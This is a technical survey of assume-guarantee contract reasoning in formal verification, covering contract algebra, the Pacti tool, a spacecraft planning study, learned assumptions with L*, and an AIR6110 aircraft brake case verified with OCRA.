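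Saturation matters when comparing contracts. Take one contract that assumes i ≤ 2 and promises m ≤ 2i + 1, and another that assumes i ≤ 1 and promises m ≤ 3. The first refines the second, because it tolerates more inputs and 2i + 1 is at most 3 whenever i ≤ 1. But the first guarantee allows i = 2 and m = 5, which the second guarantee, as written, excludes. Saturation removes this conflict by widening the second guarantee to allow any m when i > 1, where the contract promises nothing. For saturated contracts, (A₁, G₁) refines (A₂, G₂) exactly when A₁ contains A₂ and G₂ contains G₁.

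The other main operations have these formulas, again for saturated contracts:

| Operation | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Composition of (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) | (A₁ and A₂), or not G₁, or not G₂ | G₁ and G₂ |
| Conjunction of the same two | A₁ or A₂ | G₁ and G₂ |
| Merging of the same two | A₁ and A₂ | (G₁ and G₂), or not A₁, or not A₂ |
| Quotient of (A, G) by (A₁, G₁) | A and G₁ | (A₁ and G), or not A, or not G₁ |

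Composition gives what a system made of two parts needs and delivers. Conjunction and merging combine several contracts for the same part. The quotient gives the contract of a part that is still missing. Incer Romeo (2022) counts eight operations in *The Algebra of Contracts*. Researchers already knew composition, conjunction and disjunction before his work. He and his co-workers added merging and a counterpart for each of these four operations, such as the quotient for composition.

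The composed assumption in the table follows from the requirement that each part, together with the outside environment, must be a suitable environment for the other part. Anything that satisfies the composed assumption and G₂ must therefore satisfy A₁, and anything that satisfies the composed assumption and G₁ must satisfy A₂. The composed assumption is the weakest one that meets both conditions. Because of the terms "not G₁" and "not G₂", it places no requirements on the outside environment once a part has broken its contract.

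Benveniste and colleagues derive such requirements from a *meta-theory*, which does not specify what a component is and describes a contract only by its set of environments and its set of components. Conjunction is the least demanding contract that refines both originals. Composition is the most demanding contract that every pair of correct parts satisfies together, provided that its environments suit each part in the way just described. A particular theory, whether about sets of behaviours or interface automata, must supply formulas that meet these definitions.

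In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin used the proof assistant Coq to check this for sets of behaviours. They proved that saturation does not change what satisfies a contract, and that the formulas for refinement and conjunction agree with the meta-theory. The proofs carry over to any logic that has the usual set operations. The article's printed definition of conjunction swaps "and" and "or", while the Coq code has them right, which illustrates why machine checking helps.

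### Two parts in series

Suppose part 1 reads a number i and produces a number m, and part 2 reads m and produces o.

- Part 1 assumes i ≤ 2 and promises m ≤ 2i + 1.
- Part 2 assumes m ≤ 4 and promises o ≤ m + 1.

Someone who buys the pair as one device sees only i and o, so the contract of the pair should not mention m. Eliminating m takes three steps:

1. Part 2 needs m ≤ 4. Part 1 promises only that m is at most 2i + 1, so m ≤ 4 is certain only if 2i + 1 ≤ 4, which means i ≤ 1.5.
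2. Part 1 needs i ≤ 2, which now follows from i ≤ 1.5 and can be dropped.
3. Since o ≤ m + 1 and m ≤ 2i + 1, o is at most 2i + 2.

The composed contract assumes i ≤ 1.5 and guarantees o ≤ 2i + 2. For example, when i = 1, m is at most 3 and o is at most 4.

At i = 1.8, the composed contract guarantees nothing. Part 1's assumption holds, so m is at most 4.6. If m is 4.5, part 2's assumption fails and o may be 1,000, even though both parts satisfy their contracts. A designer who reads only part 1's datasheet would think 1.8 is a safe input, because part 1 accepts anything up to 2.

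Sometimes no limit on the input can make two parts compatible. In an example from Rouquette and colleagues, the first part guarantees only an output between −3 and 3, while the second assumes an input of at most 0.2. Pacti then reports that the guarantee is too weak for the assumption.

The same calculation helps find faults in a finished system. Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give each contract one of three values for a recorded run. A contract is "idle" if its assumption fails, "active" if both its assumption and its guarantee hold, and "fail" if only the assumption holds. At i = 1.8 and m = 4.5, part 1 is active and part 2 is idle, so neither is at fault. A run with i = 1, m = 4 and o = 4.5 violates the pair's guarantee that o ≤ 4. Part 2 is active in that run, because 4 is a permitted input and 4.5 is less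 than 5, but part 1 fails, because it should have kept m to 3.

Graebener and colleagues extended Pacti to record which component constraints it used to derive each system constraint. When a system guarantee fails, an engineer only has to check those few constraints against the log. This helps with large systems, whose logs may contain errors unrelated to the failure. The method does not find faults that never violate a system guarantee. If o had been 3 in the example, part 1 would still have been faulty, but the system guarantee would have held, so the method would not have found the fault. Graebener and colleagues demonstrated the method on small examples and on cases inspired by a self-driving car in a DARPA competition.

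### Missing parts and multiple contracts

Suppose a customer wants a device that assumes i ≤ 2 and promises o ≤ 2i + 2, and the manufacturer already has part 1. The quotient is the contract for the missing part. That part may assume that i ≤ 2 and that part 1 keeps its promise, so its contract assumes m ≤ 5. It has no access to i, so to ensure o ≤ 2i + 2 it must promise o ≤ m + 1. Part 2 doesn't refine this contract because it tolerates only m ≤ 4, so the manufacturer has to change it to accept m up to 5.

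Incer and colleagues apply the quotient to a self-driving car at a crosswalk. The car has a detector that recognises pedestrians and a controller that reacts to them. They require the car to behave correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance, between 1 and 10. The controller achieves a probability of at least 1.58 times the detection rate minus 0.622, provided the rate is at least 0.6. The quotient is a contract that requires a detection rate of at least 1.02 − 0.063d and never below 0.6, which is about 96% at a distance of 1 and 70% at a distance of 5. A team that trains a detector can test it against these figures without the rest of the car. The figures are only as accurate as the formula for the controller, which Incer and colleagues fitted to probabilities computed for a sample of detection rates.

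One part often has several contracts, each covering one aspect, or *viewpoint*. Suppose part 1 has a second contract that assumes a temperature of at most 40 °C and promises that the part uses at most 5 watts. Under the conjunction of its two contracts, part 1 must respect the power limit at 40 °C or below even if i is 3. Under the merged contract, it need not keep either promise if i is 3. Merging therefore demands less of the part and more of the environment, which has to meet both assumptions. Incer and colleagues recommend merging for viewpoints that must hold at the same time, and the spacecraft study uses it.

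### Planning the approach to an asteroid

The spacecraft has four tasks. It sends data to Earth, charges its battery, photographs the asteroid and corrects its course. Each needs a different orientation, so the spacecraft does one at a time. Rouquette and colleagues describe its condition with five numbers:

- the charge of the battery;
- the share of its data storage in use;
- the total data collected;
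- the uncertainty about its trajectory;
- its progress towards the asteroid.

They treat each task as a component. The inputs are the condition at the start and the duration of the task, and the outputs are the condition at the end. A mission plan is then a chain like the two parts above, except that the parts follow one another in time. They write the contracts separately for three viewpoints:

- *Power.* Charging raises the battery charge by an amount between the lowest and highest charging rate times the duration. Every other task lowers it in the same way, at its own range of rates.
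- *Science and communication.* Sending data empties the storage at a rate within a given range, and observing the asteroid fills it. The other tasks don't affect it.
- *Navigation.* Turning towards the Earth or the Sun adds a limited amount of uncertainty, however long the task lasts. Observing the asteroid usually reduces the uncertainty, and firing the thrusters increases it but brings the spacecraft nearer.

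A course correction has two stages, heating the thrusters and firing them, so a plan that uses each task once has five steps. Pacti composed the steps for each viewpoint and merged the three results. The composed power contract assumes that the starting charge covers the highest possible consumption during the first step, when the spacecraft sends data. None of the tasks has this assumption on its own. If the first step can use 0.5% of the battery per second and lasts 40 seconds, the battery must start with at least 20%.

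The study then asked which spacecraft designs could meet which requirements. Rouquette and colleagues drew 200 random designs, each with ranges for 12 capabilities such as charging rate and downlink speed, and 100 random sets of requirements. The requirements included a minimum charge of between 60% and 90% and a minimum duration of between 10 and 50 seconds for each step. This gives 20,000 combinations, which they checked on a workstation with 16 cores:

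| | 5-step plan | 20-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute the plans' contracts | 16.3 seconds | 97.8 seconds |
| Time to check 20,000 combinations | 3 min 10 s | 4 min 11 s |
| Combinations that passed | 401 | 244 |

The article's text gives the share that passed as under 1%, but these counts work out to 2.0% and 1.2%. Computing contracts for plans four times as long took six times as long, so computing time grew only somewhat faster than plan length over this range. An engineer could change a requirement and see the effect within minutes.

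The check merges the requirements with the plan's contract, and a combination passes if the two are compatible. This does not prove that every behaviour of the plan meets the requirements, which would take a refinement check. In one plan that passed, the computed range of battery charge stays high throughout, while in another it is wide and can reach low levels. Rouquette and colleagues suggest comparing such plans with simulations. They present the study as a way to explore designs early, and the spacecraft capabilities it uses are random samples rather than measurements of a real spacecraft.

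### Limits of a contract over outside variables

In the two-part example, the composed contract gives no guarantee for i = 1.8, even in runs where m happens to be 3.5 and part 2 therefore guarantees o ≤ 4.5. The exact formula covers those runs because its assumption can include m. But an outside user cannot see or control m, so an assumption about m is no use to them. Pacti replaces the exact result with a weaker contract over the outside variables. Incer and colleagues prove that this is sound, because any system that satisfies the exact contract also satisfies the weaker one.

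The loss can matter if a third part reads both m and o. Once Pacti has composed the first two parts, m is gone, and the third part's assumption about m cannot be discharged. So in the 2023 version, the result can depend on the order in which an engineer composes the parts. Graebener and colleagues advise choosing an order that keeps the variables needed later. The final steps of the spacecraft's plan show a milder loss. Rouquette and colleagues found wider ranges for the last values than for those in the middle of the plan, because the constraints of the following steps narrow the middle ranges.

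Pacti also needs a form in which it can eliminate variables, and for physical quantities it uses linear inequalities. This was a problem for Rouquette and colleagues in a second study, of an aircraft's fuel system, because the heat in the fuel depends on its flow rate multiplied by its temperature, which is not linear. They fixed the flow rate at one value after another, computed the system's contract each time, and checked whether it refined a specification that the fuel must reach the engine at between 300 and 330 kelvin. This proves the property only for the flow rates they tried, but they could still compare designs. With a fixed heat exchanger, no setting worked at all altitudes and thrust levels, whereas with an adjustable one, two pump settings seemed to be enough.

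Some requirements cannot be expressed as sets of behaviours. An example is the security requirement that secret inputs must not influence public outputs. No single run violates it, because a violation appears only in a comparison of two runs with different secrets. Incer Romeo therefore extends the theory to *hypercontracts*, whose assumptions and guarantees can be about sets of runs.

### Promises that no component can keep

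A contract can be free of contradictions and still have no implementation, and one of the spacecraft's contracts is an example. The power contract of an observation assumes only that the starting charge and the duration are not negative. It guarantees that the charge will fall in proportion to the duration and that the final charge will be between 0 and 100%. If the spacecraft uses at least 0.5% per second and starts at 50%, a 200-second observation would use at least 100% of the battery, so no final charge satisfies both guarantees. Both can hold for short observations, so the overall guarantee is not empty and a simple check for contradictions would not reveal the problem.

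The storage contract for the same task avoids this by assuming enough free storage at the start for the most data the observation can produce. The power contract lacks the matching assumption about the battery. The later search over requirements should exclude plans that drain the battery, since it requires a minimum charge, but a supplier who received only the power contract could not fulfil that contract.

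In the theory, a component can satisfy such a contract by having no behaviours for the difficult inputs. Kastenbaum and colleagues treat a component with no behaviours at all as one that cannot be built, but this does not exclude a component that lacks them only for long observations. A real device cannot prevent someone from choosing a long observation, and it must have some behaviour for every input that the assumption allows. Its output also cannot depend on future inputs, so a contract that requires today's output to equal tomorrow's input has no implementation either, although many runs satisfy it.

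### Loops and time

In the formulas, a contract is a plain implication, which is too weak for circular reasoning, so the algebra isn't enough to prove that the variables of the two copying programs stay at 0. Pacti reports an error if two parts take inputs from each other and their assumptions depend on those inputs.

Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, show how strict this limit is. They consider a network, such as connected water tanks, in which each member has its own requirement over time. The designer divides the members into groups and gives each group a contract that assumes something about its neighbours. They prove that these contracts ensure all the requirements exactly when every assumption about a neighbour follows from that neighbour's own requirement and the assumptions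 form no loop. A loop is a chain of groups that returns to its start, in which each group could physically violate an assumption of the next. Loops are therefore allowed only if the contracts contain something stronger than plain implication, such as the one-step-longer reading. They know of no general method for building controllers that satisfy that reading for arbitrary temporal requirements.

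Grouping components can create a loop of assumptions where there was none. Suppose four tanks stand in a ring, and tank 2 makes an assumption about tank 1 while tank 4 makes one about tank 3. If the designer groups 2 with 3 and 1 with 4, each group relies on the other and the proof fails. Kanno and colleagues give a condition that rules out such loops for every possible grouping, so the designer can choose groups without checking for them. Small groups need less computation, but their controllers have to be more cautious because they treat more of the network as an unknown disturbance.

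Until recently, Pacti could compute composed contracts only for formulas without time. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extended it to a class of temporal formulas called GR(1). These formulas can state what holds at the start, what always holds, and what keeps happening, so they include some liveness properties. Earlier tools for temporal contracts check a system contract written by the designer, whereas Pacti now computes one. The difficulty is again eliminating the inside variables. If the exact result is not a GR(1) formula, the tool may return a stricter assumption or a weaker guarantee than necessary.

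Their example is automatic emergency braking. A supervisor reads the distance d to an obstacle and commands a speed, which the vehicle follows to within 0.5 metres per second. The target is a vehicle speed of at most d − 1 at the next step, one second later, which leaves at least one metre of clearance. The quotient of this target by the vehicle's contract describes the supervisor. A command of at most d − 1.5 is enough, because the vehicle may exceed the command by up to 0.5 metres per second.

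The car must also keep making progress, since a car that never moves would meet the target. The supervisor can promise to command motion again and again only if the road keeps clearing. In an earlier version of the case study, the supervisor assumed that moments without an urgent hazard would keep occurring, and that moments without a warning would too. Narter and colleagues noticed that this was too weak, because urgent hazards and warnings could alternate forever and the car would never move. They assume instead that moments with neither an urgent hazard nor a warning keep occurring.

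## An experiment on whether splitting a proof saves work

Narter and colleagues had to notice for themselves that the old assumption about hazards was too weak, and most assumptions depend on this kind of insight. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) found that the success of assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems depended critically on building suitable abstract descriptions of components. Because people had to do this by hand, it was also hard to find out whether splitting a proof saves work at all. Any comparison with monolithic verification would partly measure the engineers' skill at writing assumptions. Algorithms that find assumptions automatically make a fairer comparison possible.

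### The weakest assumption

Suppose M₂ has to satisfy a safety property P, and M₁ is the rest of the system. Many different assumptions might work in the one-way rule. The *weakest assumption* of M₂ for P allows exactly those behaviours of the environment that cannot lead to a violation of P. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe it as safe, because M₂ satisfies P whenever the assumption holds, and permissive, because every environment in which P holds satisfies it. So M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P exactly when M₁ satisfies the weakest assumption.

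A proof of correctness can also use a stricter assumption, but the system may still be correct if M₁ violates it, whereas violating the weakest assumption means the system has an error. The weakest assumption always exists for a finite component, and a computer can construct it. But it has to cover every possible environment, so it may be far more detailed than a proof about one M₁ requires.

In 2003 Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu proposed approaching the weakest assumption through a series of guesses and stopping as soon as one of them settles the question. The guesses come from L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns an unknown finite automaton from two kinds of information: whether particular sequences belong to it, and counterexamples to wrong guesses. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, describe the whole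 procedure:

1. L* picks short sequences of actions at the interface. For each one, a model checker simulates M₂ with a partner that performs exactly this sequence, and records whether P can fail.
2. From the answers L* builds an automaton A, its current guess.
3. The model checker tests ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨P⟩. If this fails, A allows something harmful. The counterexample goes back to L*, which makes a new guess.
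4. Otherwise the model checker tests ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩. If this holds, both premises of the one-way rule are true and the proof is finished.
5. If it fails, M₁ can do something that A excludes. The model checker simulates that sequence on M₂. If P fails, the system has a real error. If P holds, A was too strict, and the sequence goes back to L*.

The procedure always ends, because each guess has more states than the one before and no guess has more states than the weakest assumption. If the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong guesses. Once L* guesses the weakest assumption, step 3 succeeds and steps 4 and 5 give a definite answer.

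### A sender and a receiver

Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate this with a small communication channel. A sender takes an `input` from outside, passes it on with `send`, and waits for `ack`. A receiver takes part in the `send`, produces an `output`, and then takes part in the `ack`. The property P is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. The task is to find an assumption about the receiver under which the sender satisfies P. The assumption can mention `send`, `output` and `ack`.

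L* first tests single actions. An `output` at the start violates P, because an input may not have happened yet. A `send` is harmless, and so is an `ack`, because the sender won't take part in an `ack` before it has sent anything. These tests don't distinguish the state after a `send` from the start state, so L*'s first guess has a single state. It allows `send` and `ack` in any order and never allows `output`.

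Step 3 rejects this guess. The sender can take an input, send it, receive an `ack`, and take a second input before any output. At the interface this run is `send`, `ack`. L* now records for every sequence whether it is still harmless when an `ack` follows:

| Sequence | Harmless? | Harmless with `ack` added? |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | yes | yes |
| `ack` | yes | yes |
| `send` | yes | no |
| `send`, `output` | yes | yes |
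| `output` | no | no |

Sequences with the same answers share a state. The second guess therefore has two states, plus an error state that no allowed behaviour reaches:

```
0  ready       ack    -> 0      send -> 1
1  data sent   output -> 0      send -> 0
```

This guess excludes an `ack` directly after a `send`. The sender satisfies P under this guess, and the receiver satisfies the guess, so the proof is complete after two guesses. The second `send` in state 1 is harmless because the sender never sends twice without an `ack` in between.

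Suppose the receiver can take several `send`s before it produces an output. It can then do `send`, `send`, `output`, which the second guess excludes. In step 5 the simulation shows that the sender never takes part in the second `send`, so P holds and the guess was too strict. Two more guesses lead to the weakest assumption, which the larger receiver satisfies.

### Every way to split a system in two

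Jamieson Cobleigh, who had helped to invent this method, then used it with Avrunin and Clarke to test whether splitting a proof saves work (*Breaking up is hard to do*, 2008). They studied a set of concurrent systems that contain repeated tasks. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, these included a self-service gas station, with customers, pumps and an operator, and Chiron, a graphical user interface in which "artists" receive notice of events. Adding customers or artists makes these systems larger.

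They considered every way of dividing a system's tasks into two groups. The number of splits grows fast, reaching 511 for ten tasks. They ran the comparison in two verifiers. LTSA composes automata like those above, and FLAVERS applies flow analysis to concurrent programs. They then increased the number of repeated tasks to see whether splitting could verify larger systems than monolithic verification.

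It did so in only a few cases, and then only for systems a few sizes larger. Cobleigh and colleagues called the results discouraging. In a first version, published in 2006, they had written that their preliminary results raised doubts about the usefulness of assume-guarantee reasoning.

Păsăreanu and colleagues, including Cobleigh, describe the 2006 results more favourably. They write that for most of the four gas station properties and nine Chiron properties, the best splits did better than monolithic verification, with assumptions of only one state. The two descriptions are compatible, because a method can do less work than monolithic verification on a small system and still fail at nearly the same system size.

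The study tried every split, so a poor choice of groups is unlikely to explain the negative result. But the study kept each task whole, used the one-way rule, and represented assumptions as automata whose states the computer lists one by one. Later methods have changed each of these choices.

### Fewer actions in the assumption

In the 2006 study, assumptions could include every action through which the two groups interact. Păsăreanu and colleagues show how this can make an assumption larger than necessary, using a server that lets two clients take turns with a resource. Each client can request the resource and cancel, and the server can grant or deny a request, which makes eight actions in total. With all eight, L* learns an assumption with eight states. With only the grants and cancellations, it learns one with three states, which is enough to prove that the clients never use the resource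 at the same time.

Their tool starts with the interface actions that occur in the property. If it finds a counterexample, it checks whether the violation is still possible when it considers all eight actions. If not, the tool adds an action missing from the counterexample and restarts learning.

They tested this on some of the harder gas station and Chiron properties and on software from NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several users compete for shared resources. The rover property was that communication and driving never happen at the same time. Each run had 1 GB of memory and 30 minutes. With all the interface actions, learning failed in all but one case. With the smaller sets it usually finished:

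| System | Learned assumptions | Whole system at once |
|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 46.9 s, 5.3 MB | 0.8 s, 6.3 MB |
| Chiron, first property, 5 artists | 6.6 s, 7.8 MB | 1.2 s, 13.4 MB |
| Chiron, second property, 5 artists | failed | 1.5 s, 15.7 MB |
| Rover, 5 users | 35.2 s, 19.0 MB | 27.7 s, 14.2 MB |
| Rover, 6 users | 91.8 s, 47.1 MB | out of memory |

The rover property was the only one for which splitting succeeded and monolithic verification failed, and the tests stopped at six users, so they don't show how far the advantage extends. For the gas station and the first Chiron property, learning used less memory than monolithic verification at the largest size but took about 60 and 5 times as long, respectively. Because the gas station and Chiron properties were chosen for their difficulty, the table probably understates the method's average performance.

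### Different splits

For the table above, Păsăreanu and colleagues treated the components one at a time. The remaining components had to satisfy the assumption that the first component needed. Proving this required an assumption for the second component, and so on. They also tried dividing each system into two large groups. The better choice depended on the property. For a rover with four users, the two-group split took 1,194 seconds and the one-at-a-time method took 14. For the second Chiron property with five artists, the two-group split took 18 seconds and the one-at-a-time method failed.

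The order of the components in the chain also matters. The researchers chose the order that kept the interfaces smallest, but some larger systems had too many orders to list, so for those they reused the order that had worked for a smaller version.

A split also does not have to follow the program's own units. Nam and Alur (2006) used a tool to divide the model by hypergraph partitioning, which sorts items into groups with few connections between them. Dardik and Kang start from a single description of two-phase commit with three variables, and divide the variables between the machines and the manager.

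### Assumptions that rely on each other

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried two other rules. Neither did better in general, although one of them, which uses an assumption for every component and combines the assumptions at the end, proved the second Chiron property for five artists in 58 seconds. Neither rule uses induction over time, the technique that makes circular contracts sound.

Abd Elkader (2016), in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automated a rule that does. He wrote this thesis under Orna Grumberg and Sharon Shoham, with help from Păsăreanu. The rule uses two helper properties, g₁ and g₂:

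- M₁ satisfies g₁ at least one step longer than g₂ holds.
- M₂ satisfies g₂ at least one step longer than g₁ holds.
- g₁ and g₂ together imply P.

The rule can use smaller assumptions than the one-way rule, in which A has to allow everything M₁ can do in any environment. Here g₁ only has to allow what M₁ does while M₂ behaves properly.

The two helpers have to fit together, so the algorithm searches for them as a pair. Suppose a check fails because M₁ can perform a sequence that g₂ allows and then take a step that g₁ forbids. Either g₂ should have excluded the sequence or g₁ should have allowed the step. The algorithm records this as a constraint and passes all constraints so far to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The solver looks for a pair of the current size that meets the constraints, and the algorithm allows more states only if none exists,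 so the resulting pair is the smallest that works.

In all of Abd Elkader's examples, the two helpers together had fewer states than the single assumption that L* learned for the one-way rule, and on larger examples his method was also significantly faster. But these gains are over one-way learning, which often did worse than monolithic verification in the earlier tests, so they don't answer Cobleigh and colleagues' question of whether splitting a proof saves work.

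### Assumptions that aren't learned automata

L* always produces a deterministic automaton, in which a sequence of actions leads to only one state. A nondeterministic automaton for the same behaviours can be much smaller. Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou therefore build the assumption as a simplified, possibly nondeterministic version of the component itself, and refine it when it is too crude (*Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*). Others have used logical formulas instead of lists of states.

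If a program handles unlimited data, a finite automaton may not be able to express the weakest assumption. The method in *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* is still guaranteed to finish if the program satisfies its specification. If not, the method tries to repair the program. In one example, a program encrypts a password by doubling it, which overflows if the password is 2⁶³. The repair limits passwords to smaller numbers.

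Dardik and Kang use existing search methods to find their local invariants, so their approach benefits when those methods improve. They compare it with searching for a single invariant of the whole protocol, looking at whether a search succeeds and how long it takes. In their two case studies, the evidence favoured splitting the proof.

### When splitting pays

Păsăreanu and colleagues repeat an earlier finding that splitting works best for well-structured systems with small interfaces. Their figures suggest that the growth of the assumption also matters. For the rover, the assumption had 6 states with two users and gained two states with each further user, while monolithic verification ran out of memory at six users. For the first Chiron property, the two-group split needed assumptions of 8, 20, 38 and 110 states for two, three, four and five artists, and it failed at five.

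Splitting can be slower even when the assumption is small. The gas station's assumption had 25 states regardless of the number of customers, but splitting was slower because checking all five customers at once took less than a second. Splitting can save work only when the whole system is near or beyond the checker's limits. These patterns come from a handful of systems, and I know of no formula that predicts the result for a new one.

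Splitting also did far better when people supplied the lemmas, as McMillan did for Tomasulo's algorithm. The 2008 study measured how well an automatic search does without such help.

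## An aircraft brake and a truck fuel gauge verified with contracts

Different companies often build the parts of one aircraft or truck, so engineers already have to write requirements for each part. They can turn those requirements into contracts instead of leaving an algorithm to search for assumptions. In 2011 SAE International, an engineering standards body, published AIR6110, a detailed example of how a manufacturer would develop the wheel brakes of an imaginary airliner for 300 to 350 passengers, following practices that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, rebuilt the designs in AIR6110 as formal models with contracts. They worked at Boeing and at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Italy.

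### The brakes

The airliner has eight braked wheels, four on each main landing gear. In normal operation a pump feeds the "green" hydraulic circuit, which has one meter valve per wheel to control the pressure. The pilot's pedals send electrical signals to a control computer, which opens the valves and releases the brake on any wheel that skids. If the green circuit loses pressure, a selector valve switches to the "blue" circuit, where the pedals move the valves mechanically and the wheels brake in pairs. An accumulator, which stores fluid under pressure, backs up the blue pump.

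AIR6110 develops the brakes through four designs, and Bozzano and colleagues added a fifth, Arch2bis:

| Design | Hydraulics | Control | Reason for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch1 | one circuit | one computer | starting point |
| Arch2 | green and blue circuits | two computers | a safety assessment called for backups |
| Arch3 | same as Arch2 | one computer with two channels | lower cost, easier maintenance |
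| Arch4 | accumulator moved ahead of the selector valve | same as Arch3 | in Arch3, both circuits could brake at once |
| Arch2bis | same as Arch4 | same as Arch2 | to test whether the Arch4 change would have helped earlier |

In Arch4 and Arch2bis the selector valve also switches to the blue circuit when the control system reports that it has failed.

### From a requirement to a valve

One of AIR6110's safety requirements is that undetected, unwanted braking of a single wheel during take-off, without locking the wheel, must be "extremely improbable". In aviation this means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Bozzano and colleagues left the probability and the flight phase out of the contracts and required that the event never happen. In *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (2015), a longer report on the same work, they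 give the contract for wheel 1, which in simplified notation is:

```
assume:    true
guarantee: never (left pedal released  and  aircraft moving  and
                  braking force on wheel 1 > 0  and  wheel 1 rolling)
```

This guarantee has to follow from the contracts of the parts. For the green circuit, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The pedal sensor reports a pressed pedal only if the pilot is pressing it.
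2. The control computer sends a brake command only if the sensor reports a pressed pedal.
3. The meter valve lets pressure through only if it receives a command.
4. The brake applies force only if it receives pressure.

Force on the wheel therefore implies a pressed pedal. In the model every part except the wheel reacts within a single time step, so no force lingers after the pilot lets go. The meter valve, at the bottom of the hierarchy, has this contract:

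```
inputs:    electrical command, mechanical command, pressure_in
output:    pressure_out
assume:    true
guarantee: always (pressure_out > 0  exactly when
                   there is a command and pressure_in > 0)
```

The valve's implementation is one line that passes on the incoming pressure if there is a command and outputs zero otherwise. A model checker confirms that this line satisfies the contract.

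The five models each contain 100 to 169 components and 121 to 142 contracts. To keep them small, Bozzano and colleagues represented pressure as a whole number from 0 to 10 and commands as on or off, and gave the accumulator an unlimited supply. The proofs therefore can't show whether the brakes have enough pressure to stop the aircraft.

### How OCRA checks a refinement

OCRA, the contract tool in this study, has to prove that the parts' contracts together refine the contract of the component they form. Its contracts are temporal logic formulas, each describing a set of runs. One formula *entails* another if every run that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

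Suppose a component has the contract (A, G), and its parts have the contracts (A₁, G₁) to (Aₙ, Gₙ). According to Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta, in *OCRA*, the tool generates two kinds of proof obligation:

- *The parts deliver the guarantee.* The connections between the parts, together with "Aᵢ implies Gᵢ" for every part, must entail "A implies G".
- *Each part gets a suitable environment.* For each part i, the assumption A, the connections, and "Aⱼ implies Gⱼ" for every other part j must together entail Aᵢ.

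*Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems* (Cimatti and Tonetta, 2014) proves that the refinement is correct exactly when all these entailments hold. To check an entailment, OCRA searches for a run that satisfies the premises and violates the conclusion. If no such run exists, the entailment holds. Otherwise, the run is a counterexample that the engineer can inspect. When variables have finitely many values and time moves in steps, a model checker can always determine whether a counterexample exists. With continuous time and quantities, the problem is undecidable, so OCRA looks for counterexamples only up to some length and can miss longer ones.

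Cimatti and Tonetta illustrate this with an older, smaller model of the same kind of brake. The system must react to the pedals within 10 time units, assuming that its two pedal signals always agree and at most one fault occurs. The control computer guarantees a new command within 5 units as long as its output is valid, and a separate contract guarantees that one fault can't make the output invalid. The hydraulics guarantee a change in brake pressure within 5 units of a new command, which brings the total to the limit of 10. The control computer's assumptions match the system's, and the hydraulics assume nothing, so the second kind of obligation holds too.

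OCRA found a mistake in an earlier formalisation of this brake by other researchers. A switch selects either the main control unit or its backup, and one of the switch's contracts assumed that the main unit was always selected. No other part can ensure this, because the main unit can fail. Cimatti and Tonetta moved the condition into the guarantee, which became "if the main unit is always selected, the output follows within a set time". The same switches satisfy both versions, but the new one requires nothing of the environment. The earlier researchers had missed the mistake because their definition of a contract did not require the environment to meet the assumption. OCRA also found a mistake by Cimatti and Tonetta, who had defined the control computer's output as valid only if both units were valid. It returned a counterexample in which a single fault made the output invalid.

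OCRA's premises are plain implications, as in the algebra of contracts. A circular argument like the one about the two copying programs therefore works only if the engineer writes into the guarantees that they hold one step longer than the assumptions.

### An assumption that exposed a flaw

All five brake designs passed their first refinement checks. AIR6110 also requires that the alternate brakes (the blue circuit) stay off while the normal ones are in use. To cover this requirement, Bozzano and colleagues added an assumption to each wheel brake's contract that the brake never receives pressure from both circuits at once. The check then failed on Arch2.

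In the counterexample, the green circuit is supplying wheel 8 when the blue pump loses its hydraulic supply and the pilot presses the right pedal. The accumulator releases its pressure to replace the pump's. In Arch2 the accumulator sits after the selector valve, so its pressure reaches the blue brakes even though the valve has shut off the blue circuit. Wheel 8 then receives pressure from both circuits. Bozzano and colleagues add that a fault in the accumulator could cause braking that the pilot did not command.

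AIR6110 reports this problem only for Arch3, where a simulation revealed it. The comparison of control computers that led from Arch2 to Arch3 therefore used a design that already had the flaw. Arch2bis, with the accumulator ahead of the selector valve, passes every check, including the new assumption. The tool could have found the flaw at Arch2, but only after someone had written the requirement as an assumption.

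Building the models exposed a gap in AIR6110 too. Its diagrams merge the commands of the two control computers with a simple "or", so a failed computer could keep sending bad commands. Bozzano and colleagues replaced the "or" with a switch that ignores a computer whose output is invalid. They conclude that AIR6110 leaves out important information that its readers are expected to know.

### Checking times

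Bozzano and colleagues also checked each design as a whole, without contracts. The table gives the times in seconds, using their fastest method for the whole system, an algorithm called IC3:

| Design | Whole system | With contracts | Longest single contract check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch1 | 56.6 | 1,428.3 | 439.6 |
| Arch2 | 153.3 | 103.3 | 24.1 |
| Arch2bis | 153.2 | 33.6 | 1.4 |
| Arch3 | 159.0 | 74.2 | 10.7 |
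| Arch4 | 158.5 | 31.0 | 1.8 |

Verification with contracts was between 1.5 and 5 times faster on four of the designs. The individual checks don't depend on each other, so with enough computers the total time would fall to roughly the time in the last column. On Arch1, the simplest design, using contracts was 25 times slower. Bozzano and colleagues suspect that some of its contracts were badly chosen, but they hadn't investigated.

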